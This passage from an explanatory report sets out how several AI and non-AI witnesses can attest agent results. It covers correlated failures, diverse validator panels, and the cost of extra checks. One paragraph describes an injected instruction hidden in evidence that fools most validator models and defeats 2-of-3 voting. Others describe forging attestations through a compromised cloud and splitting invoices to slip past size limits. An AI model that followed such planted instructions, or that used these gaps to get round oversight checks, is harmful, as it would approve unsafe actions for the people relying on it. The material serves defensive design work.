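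Removing evidence is different from forging it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker needs only two false attestations, and the cloud may supply both. Pandey and colleagues therefore also calculate the largest number of attestations that a given number of corruptions can alter. In this example, one corruption can alter two:

| Attacker's aim | Corruptions needed | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all three attestations | 2 | Cloud and W3 |
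| Block a result under the 2-of-3 rule | 1 | Cloud |
| Forge a result under the 2-of-3 rule | 1 | Cloud, if it gives access to both keys |
| Forge a result under the 3-of-3 rule | 2 | Cloud and W3 |

If W1 and W2 keep their keys in hardware that the cloud company cannot use, an attacker who breaks into the cloud can stop them from signing but cannot forge their signatures. C should therefore keep two lists for each witness, one of what could stop it from signing and one of what could make it sign a false statement.

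Witnesses can also fail together if they rely on the same evidence. If all three judging witnesses take a supplier's bank account from the same invoice, someone who alters the invoice can mislead all three. Pandey and colleagues hold that voting cannot certify a fact that has only one source. They would allow the payment only if the account is on a list approved in advance and the bank confirms that it matches the supplier's name.

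The researchers also looked for independent sources in two public collections. Among 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, about 15% appeared to have three or more separate issuing authorities, and about three-quarters had one. A country that copies a United Nations listing adds no independent evidence. In a sample of 450 software packages, none had three independent witnesses to its origin. For some packages, two apparent witnesses were both records kept by GitHub, a code-hosting service, so an attacker who compromised GitHub could forge both. The true number of independent sources may be lower in both collections, because the researchers could not see every dependency between sources.

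Even if the sources are separate, C may read them all with the same software. Pandey and colleagues count that software as a shared dependency, and their guarantee holds only if the software reads unaltered documents correctly.

### Honest witnesses that agree on a mistake

Witnesses can also fail together without an attack such as a compromised cloud. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers witnesses that follow the rules. Each one has a genuine key, replies on time, signs only one version and reports its real conclusion. Enough of them still approve a false result to give C a valid set of signatures for it.

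He and Yu describe a request to let a software account change a live system when it could previously only read data. Several AI validators receive the same request, policy and evidence. They all follow the protocol and approve the request, although the change breaks a rule meant to keep two parts of the system separate.

The protocols for Byzantine agreement described earlier limit the number of dishonest members but assume that the honest ones judge each proposal correctly, so they do not cover honest witnesses that fail together. He and Yu add two limits. The first, e, is the maximum number of honest witnesses that might approve the same false result. The second, u, is the maximum number that might fail to approve a true result in time, because they reject it, abstain or reply too late.

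Suppose up to f witnesses are dishonest, up to e honest ones may approve a false result through a shared mistake, and up to u honest ones may give no usable answer. A false result can then collect f + e signatures, so a k-of-n rule needs a k of at least f + e + 1. A true result can rely on only n − f − u signatures, so k cannot be higher than that. For example, if one witness may be dishonest, two honest ones may share a mistake and one may give no usable answer, k must be at least 4 and n at least 6. The 3-of-4 rule that protected C against one dishonest witness would fail, because the dishonest witness and the two mistaken ones could approve a false result.

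The right value of e depends on how much risk C accepts. Suppose C has five honest witnesses, and all five approve the same 1% of bad files. If C can tolerate a false acceptance rate of 2%, it may ignore these shared errors when it sets e. If it wants a rate of 0.1%, it must set e to five, and then no threshold is safe because a false result can collect all five signatures.

He and Yu distinguish errors that concentrate on one false result from errors that scatter, which may block a result but do not approve a false one. Scattering gives C little protection when the only answers are "PASSED" and "FAILED", because all witnesses that wrongly pass a file cast the same vote, whatever their reasons. If witnesses had to return the matching purchase-order number and the payable amount for each invoice, some of their mistakes would differ and C could detect them.

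The paper is theoretical. It outlines how to estimate e and u from cases with known answers, and C would have to collect those cases for its own kind of work.

### A rule that requires diversity

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a way to make shared mistakes less likely. An AI agent that wants to change a cloud system submits its plan and evidence to a panel of validators. The panel must meet set bounds on the diversity of its model families and roles, such as security auditor, database administrator and compliance officer. The decision rule becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. It also accounts for each validator's past accuracy and the estimated correlation between validators' errors, and some roles have a veto.

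If validators share a model family and C has no better evidence, the design treats their errors as highly correlated, up to a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 1, the formula for the effective number of witnesses gives one for the whole group.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios involving databases, access permissions and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel also did better than panels drawn from one model family. Median validation time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk level.

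If independent validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and all had to agree, three would approve about 0.6% and four about 0.1%. The panel's 0.3% falls between those figures, but that does not prove its members were independent, because specialist instructions and vetoes may account for much of the improvement. The safety figures also exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a panel might do worse.

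A deliberate attack is harder for a diverse group of validators to withstand, because they all have to read the agent's plan and evidence, where one hidden instruction can reach every one of them. In a test by Pandey and colleagues, a realistic injected instruction fooled four of five current models. If it fooled those four every time, any group of three would include at least two of them, so a rule requiring two of three approvals would always accept the false result. A rule requiring all three would accept it for four of the ten possible groups. Pandey and colleagues' own system executed no unsafe action in these tests. It reads each source separately, so an instruction in one document cannot change what the model extracts from another.

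### Recording witnesses and judging witnesses

Recording witnesses make no judgement about the invoices, so fewer of these problems affect them:

| Shared problem | Recording witnesses | Judging witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a shared cloud or key store | May forge all their attestations | May forge all their attestations |
| Fault in shared signing or reading software | May record the same wrong details | May record or judge the same wrong details |
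| Cases that are hard for every model | Little effect | May produce the same wrong verdict |
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | No effect on the record | May deceive all of them |

C should therefore take different precautions for each kind of witness. Recording witnesses need separate key storage, hosting and administrators. They would also benefit from separately written software, since a fault in how a shared program reads records could affect all three. Knight and Leveson's results suggest separate versions would still share some faults, but the programs in that experiment performed a much harder task than computing a hash.

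Witnesses that make judgments need the same precautions, and they also need to reach their verdicts in different ways. For example, one of them could use a second model or a fixed program.

### Another model or a fixed program?

A deterministic check is a fixed program that always gives the same answer for the same input. It can compare the amounts on an invoice and its purchase order and search for duplicate invoice numbers. It does not follow instructions hidden in the text, and it shares no training data with B's agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask for one at the top of their scale for shared components, instead of relying only on more models.

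A fixed program makes only the checks its author wrote, so it cannot interpret a vague line such as "consulting, March" without a rule for it. It can also share faults with B's agent, even if each has its own connection to the documents. For example, the people who configured the agent and those who wrote the program may have misunderstood the same payment rule.

An invented example shows how the two methods compare. Suppose 80% of the wrong verdicts involve amounts or duplicates, which the program always catches, and 20% need judgement, which it always misses. Three model witnesses together miss 4% of all the wrong verdicts. Those misses might be spread evenly, or they might fall mostly on the cases that need judgement, with a miss rate of 15% there and 1.25% elsewhere:

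| Check | Missed if errors are spread evenly | Missed if judgement cases are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Three model witnesses | 4% | 4% |
| Fixed program | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 0.8% | 3% |

The program is the weakest check by itself, but it improves the panel in either case. It helps less when the models already handle the simple comparisons well, and the remaining mistakes are the kind the models are most likely to share. To catch those mistakes, C could add a person who reads the documents without seeing the models' verdicts.

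C can find out which column is more accurate by planting errors in test files and recording each witness's answer separately. If C plants 300 errors and none gets past a majority of the witnesses, C can be about 95% confident that a majority would miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. The planted errors have to include difficult judgement cases, because a test with only wrong totals would mostly measure what the fixed program already catches.

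## What do extra witnesses cost, and when are they worth it?

Replacing one witness with three does not simply triple C's costs. Some costs grow with every witness, while others depend on how many must reply before C can pay. Under a k-of-n rule, they behave as follows:

| Cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Signing and verification | Grows with n, though C can stop verifying after k valid attestations |
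| Storage | Grows with the number of attestations C keeps |
| Repeated inference or human review | Grows with n for judging witnesses; close to zero for recording witnesses |
| Exposure of confidential data | Grows with the number of witnesses that see the documents |
| Contracts and oversight | Grows with n, but is mostly a fixed yearly sum for each witness |
| Waiting for replies | Lasts until the k-th reply arrives |
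| Blocked work | Rises with k and, for a given k, falls as n grows |

Fixed costs matter most when a witness certifies few results. Suppose it costs C $1,000 a year to vet and supervise a witness. That adds $0.10 to each result if the witness certifies 10,000 a year, but only $0.001 if it certifies a million.

The risk of a leak falls mainly on A, because the judging witnesses have to read its purchase orders. If each judging witness has a 1% chance of leaking them each year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of a leak is 1% with one witness, 3.0% with three and 4.9% with five. Recording witnesses add little to this risk because they can work from hashes.

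### Waiting for the slowest required reply

Extra witnesses can shorten the wait if C does not need all of them to reply. Suppose each witness replies within a minute 90% of the time and otherwise takes an hour. C would wait an hour for 10% of results with one witness, 2.8% under a 2-of-3 rule and 0.9% under a 3-of-5 rule. A 3-of-3 rule would raise this to 27%, because C would have to wait for the slowest witness.

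Waiting also gives the facts time to change. A might cancel an invoice after the witnesses have checked it but before C pays. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real database. In 36 runs, another program changed the data between the last check and the action. Every policy that relied only on earlier checks carried out the same 12 unsafe actions, even if the checks used independent evidence.

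The remedy was to recheck the conditions in the same database transaction as the action. When the recheck covered every condition, the researchers recorded no unsafe actions in 216 runs. C's payment software should likewise confirm, when it pays, that an invoice is still valid and unpaid, however many witnesses have signed.

### What signatures cost

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu also timed the small workflow from their stolen-key test. Over 30 tasks per condition, the workflow averaged 770.8 milliseconds without evidence and 813.1 with co-signed evidence, an increase of 5.5%. The language model's text generation took about 681 milliseconds of that time. The evidence took up 2,096 bytes.

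Thirty tasks are too few to measure such a small difference precisely. The simpler signed list does less work, since it needs no signature from the parent, yet it was slower, averaging 826.2 milliseconds.

Liu and Yu also ran the co-signed design 1,000 times on three Amazon cloud servers in separate zones. Issuing the evidence took an average of 3.651 milliseconds and verifying it took 5.015. Those figures exclude encrypted connections, signing through a key-management service, the language model and any production authorisation service. Both tests measured one added co-signature from the delegator, which is a party to the job, so they do not show how long C would wait for several independent witnesses in separate organisations.

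He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, tested their software for checking whether a change to an AI agent's memory or beliefs was authorised. They use "witness" for a data object that holds the evidence for a change, which can include attestations from outside evaluators. With no attestations, verification took a median of 6.21 milliseconds and the object occupied 1,407 bytes. With 32 attestations, the figures were 13.22 milliseconds and 14,782 bytes.

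That works out to about 0.2 milliseconds and 418 bytes per attestation. At that size, five attestations for each of a million results would take up about 2.1 gigabytes. The measurements exclude producing and sending the attestations.

Prifti and colleagues timed a fuller process that included applying the voting rule, issuing permission and writing the audit log. It added 33.3 milliseconds, or 1.1% of a three-second call to a language model. They replaced the validators' judgements with instant dummy answers, so this figure covers only these administrative steps. CoSi collected thousands of signatures in about two seconds, so signing is unlikely to limit how many witnesses C can use.

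### What judging costs

A judging witness has to repeat part of the work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that made about 65 model calls to check one typical task with 47 screenshots. Three such witnesses would make nearly 200 calls.

The price of an extra witness depends heavily on the task. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that checking a citation costs cents with a single model call and a fraction of a cent with a fixed program. Verifiers that looked up information in several steps cost two to five times as much as a single call but were not proportionally more accurate.

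In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the simulated customer and the judge used to test a shopping agent together cost an average of $0.59 per trial. For longer tasks, *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a method that selects an answer from several attempts. The method cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. Some errors survived because every attempt had made the same mistake and the checking model upheld it.

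A second check can still cost much less than the original job. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave the work of seven coding models to a separate critic, which could run its own checks but not edit anything. Each coding model then revised its work. On one benchmark, this raised total cost by 13% to 25% and the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points. On another, cost rose by at most 4% and the share solved by 3.9 to 6.6 points.

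Rejecting the coding model's finished work and telling it to continue, with no critic, raised the cost by 60% to 76% and the score by 2.1 to 6.0 points on the first benchmark. The critic in this study advised the coding model but did not certify its work, so the results do not show how often such a critic would approve a bad file.

A more expensive verifier is not necessarily more accurate. *Sherlock* (2025) found no consistent relation between a verifier's cost and its accuracy, and redundant checks sometimes made results worse. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), one verifier cost 6.9 times as much as another and scored slightly lower. The cheaper one fetched only the evidence each question required.

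A stricter judge may also reject more good work. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had several models check another model's answers to hard mathematics problems. The cheapest checker accepted 42% of the wrong answers, and two stronger ones accepted 5% to 9%. But one of the stronger checkers rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong.

Each rejection delays C or requires a human review. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and needs three minutes per invoice, the review costs $2, far more than many automated checks cost. If any witness can veto a payment, adding witnesses increases the number of false rejections. If each witness falsely rejects 5% of good files, independently of the others, three witnesses would send 14% of good files to a reviewer and five would send 23%.

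### The decision rule

C should keep adding witnesses as long as the fall in expected loss exceeds what they add in cost, including delay. Let P be the chance of a false acceptance under the present rule, P′ the chance under the new rule and L the loss from one false acceptance. With m extra witnesses at a cost of c each, the change is worthwhile if

(P − P′) × L > m × c + any added cost of delay, review and exposure.

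Suppose a false acceptance costs C $1,000 and each witness costs $0.13 per result. These prices are invented, as are the earlier risks of compromise. Leaving delay, review and exposure aside, the total expected cost per result is:

| Rule | Witness fees | Total with independent failures | Total with a tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | $0.13 | $10.13 | $10.13 |
| 2-of-3 | $0.39 | $0.69 | $1.63 |
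| 3-of-5 | $0.65 | $0.66 | $1.66 |

Moving from one witness to a 2-of-3 rule costs $0.26 and saves about $9.70 if failures are independent, or $8.76 with the shared risk, so it pays under both assumptions. Moving on to 3-of-5 costs another $0.26 and saves about $0.29 if failures are independent, or about $0.23 with the shared risk, so it pays only if failures are independent.

Moving to 2-of-3 witnesses is worthwhile once a false acceptance costs C more than about $30. Moving to 3-of-5 is worthwhile above about $900 if witnesses fail independently, and above about $1,100 if the shared risk is included. C therefore needs a precise estimate of the shared risk only if its loss would be between about $900 and $1,100.

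A higher fee affects the move to 3-of-5 much more than the move to 2-of-3. At VeriHarness's $3.92 per task, the two extra witnesses needed for either move would cost $7.84. Moving to 2-of-3 would still be worth the money, though only narrowly with the shared risk included, while moving to 3-of-5 would be far too expensive.

#### Adding delay and false alarms

The two totals for 3-of-5 differ from those for 2-of-3 by only about $0.03, so the costs left out could easily decide the matter. Suppose a result that stalls because witnesses are offline costs C $50, and a false alarm costs $2 for the reviewer. With the same 2% outage rate as before and the 5% rate of false alarms, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 has these effects per result:

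| Effect | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false acceptances | Saves $0.29 | Saves $0.23 |
| Two more fees | Costs $0.26 | Costs $0.26 |
| Fewer stalled results | Saves $0.06 | Saves $0.05 |
| More false alarms | Costs $0.17 | Costs $0.17 |
| Total | Costs $0.08 | Costs $0.15 |

With these figures, C should stop at three judging witnesses under either assumption. Recording witnesses do not judge the files, so they raise no such alarms. Without that row, the change would be worthwhile under both assumptions.

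The third witness in a 2-of-3 rule also pays for itself mainly by preventing delays. Requiring both of two witnesses to sign is harder to defeat than 2-of-3 and costs one fee less. But if each witness is offline 2% of the time, about 4% of results stall, compared with 0.12% under 2-of-3. The third witness is worth its fee if a stalled result costs more than about $9.

#### How far to trust the estimate

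The example assumes that an attacker who can get a false result accepted does so every time. If the attacker forged only one result in a hundred, moving from one witness to 2-of-3 would save less than $0.10 per result, too little to cover the $0.26. C therefore needs to estimate both the chance of compromise and how many results an attacker would exploit.

C cannot get reliable error rates from the witnesses' own reports. In another test, Rajput and colleagues used one model to check a second model's work over several rounds of training. The checker's estimate of the remaining error stayed near 3%, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. C therefore needs some files with known answers, such as the files with planted errors described earlier.

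A shared weakness does not always mean that C should use fewer checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models work that is right half the time and goes through a series of checks, each of which misses 30% of errors. After five checks, 99.8% of the accepted work would be correct if the checks were independent, but only 95.3% if their misses had a correlation of 0.3.

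Suppose a correct result is worth $100 and each check costs $0.80. The best number of checks is four if they are independent and six if they are correlated. Correlated checks are individually less useful, but four of them leave enough errors to justify two more. Adding checks helps only until C reaches the common-cause floor.

### Other ways to spend the money

Before buying more opinions, C should consider buying different evidence. Zheng and colleagues simulated agents proposing changes to computer systems, with invented prices for each kind of check. Their source of evidence could be out of date, which made some proposals unsafe:

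| Check | Price in units | Unsafe actions, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.2% |
| One check of the original source | 1 | 33.2% |
| Majority of three checks of the original source | 3 | 33.3% |
| One check of an independent source | 3 | 16.5% |

Two repeat checks did not lower the rate, while an independent source using the same resources halved it. In the invoice job, the bank could be the independent source for account numbers. However, a witness benefits from evidence only if it can interpret it. The models in this study were small, and in a further test on financial documents they did no better with the independent source.

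#### Checking where it helps most

C can also vary the check from case to case. Zheng and colleagues built a program that chose among checks using clues such as the age of the data. It lowered unsafe actions from 16.5% to 5.7% and raised the total cost from 3 units to 3.37. Part of the improvement came from sending 16.6% of cases to a person. The study set the cost of a human decision at 10 units and assumed the decision was always safe, so a real reviewer might be less worth the cost.

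*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using a fixed budget to check first where one check should reduce error most. That is not always where the vote is closest. In one of the paper's settings, nine models vote, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, a shared failure makes each model wrong 90% of the time.

With those figures, unanimous votes are wrong about 24% of the time and 5–4 votes about 21%, so an independent verifier should check the unanimous votes first. A verifier that always suffers from the same shared failure should start with the close votes, because checking unanimous ones makes the results slightly worse.

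For a job with several steps, *Odds Law* (2026) recommends spending the next dollar on the step where it would improve reliability most. A could apply this to a chain of delegates by buying more checks for the foreign-currency invoices if D makes most of the mistakes.

#### More witnesses for larger payments

The break-even losses suggest a simple rule based on the size of the payment. Suppose the witnesses attest each of the 200 invoices separately. There are 150 invoices for $20, 45 for $500 and five for $10,000, and a false acceptance loses the full amount. C could use one witness for the smallest invoices, 2-of-3 for the middle group and 3-of-5 for the largest:

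| Arrangement | Expected cost, independent failures | Expected cost, a tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| One witness for everything | $781 | $781 |
| 2-of-3 for everything | $100 | $172 |
| 3-of-5 for everything | $131 | $206 |
| Rule based on invoice size | $77 | $149 |

The rule based on size is cheapest under both assumptions, and fewer witnesses see A's documents. But an attacker can get around it by splitting a large false invoice into many small ones. C should therefore apply the limits to the total owed to each supplier over a period, as well as to single invoices.

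#### Random second checks

For a long series of small payments, random second checks may be more cost-effective than a second signature on every result. Suppose W certifies 10,000 results worth $1,000 each and has a 1% chance of being compromised throughout, in which case an attacker forges every result and nobody notices. The expected loss is $100,000, or $10 per result.

Now suppose an honest second witness rechecks a random 5% of results before payment and catches every forgery among them, and C stops using W at the first mismatch. On average, 19 forgeries get through before one is caught. The expected loss falls to 1% of $19,000, or $190, which is about $0.02 per result. The rechecks cost less than $0.01 per result, compared with $0.26 for having two extra witnesses check every result.

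These savings hold only if the attacker needs many forgeries, because a 5% check usually misses a single forgery. C also has to process results gradually, or an attacker could submit thousands at once before anyone finishes a recheck.

Rajput and colleagues compared random audits with extra verifiers in a simulation where the model doing the work learned from the errors found. Using four verifiers instead of one lowered the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Keeping one verifier and auditing a random 40% of items lowered it from 25% to 22%. The audits removed about twice as much error per extra check, but they always revealed the right answer. They would lose that advantage if such an audit cost more than about twice as much as an ordinary check.

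#### Better protection, divided work and reserves

C could instead spend the money on protecting its only witness. To match a 2-of-3 rule, it would have to cut W's 1% risk of compromise to 0.03%, or to 0.12% if a tenth of the other witnesses' risk is shared. Secure hardware might do this for key theft, though not for mistaken judgements. Keeping a single witness also means that no other company has to see A's documents.

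Dividing the results among several witnesses limits the damage from one compromised witness but doesn't reduce the average loss. It requires no extra fee per result, but it does add the fixed cost of vetting each witness.

A k-of-n rule is cheaper if C asks only k witnesses at first and keeps the others in reserve. Under 2-of-3, C would ask W3 only if W1 or W2 failed to reply or refused to sign, and an attacker would still need two false attestations. If each witness is offline 2% of the time, C would pay for an average of about 2.04 witnesses per result instead of three.

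With reserves, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 would cost about $0.13 per result instead of $0.26, before counting delay and false alarms, so it would be worth the money under both assumptions about shared risk. However, results would take longer whenever C has to call on a reserve, and C would still have to keep all five witnesses under contract.
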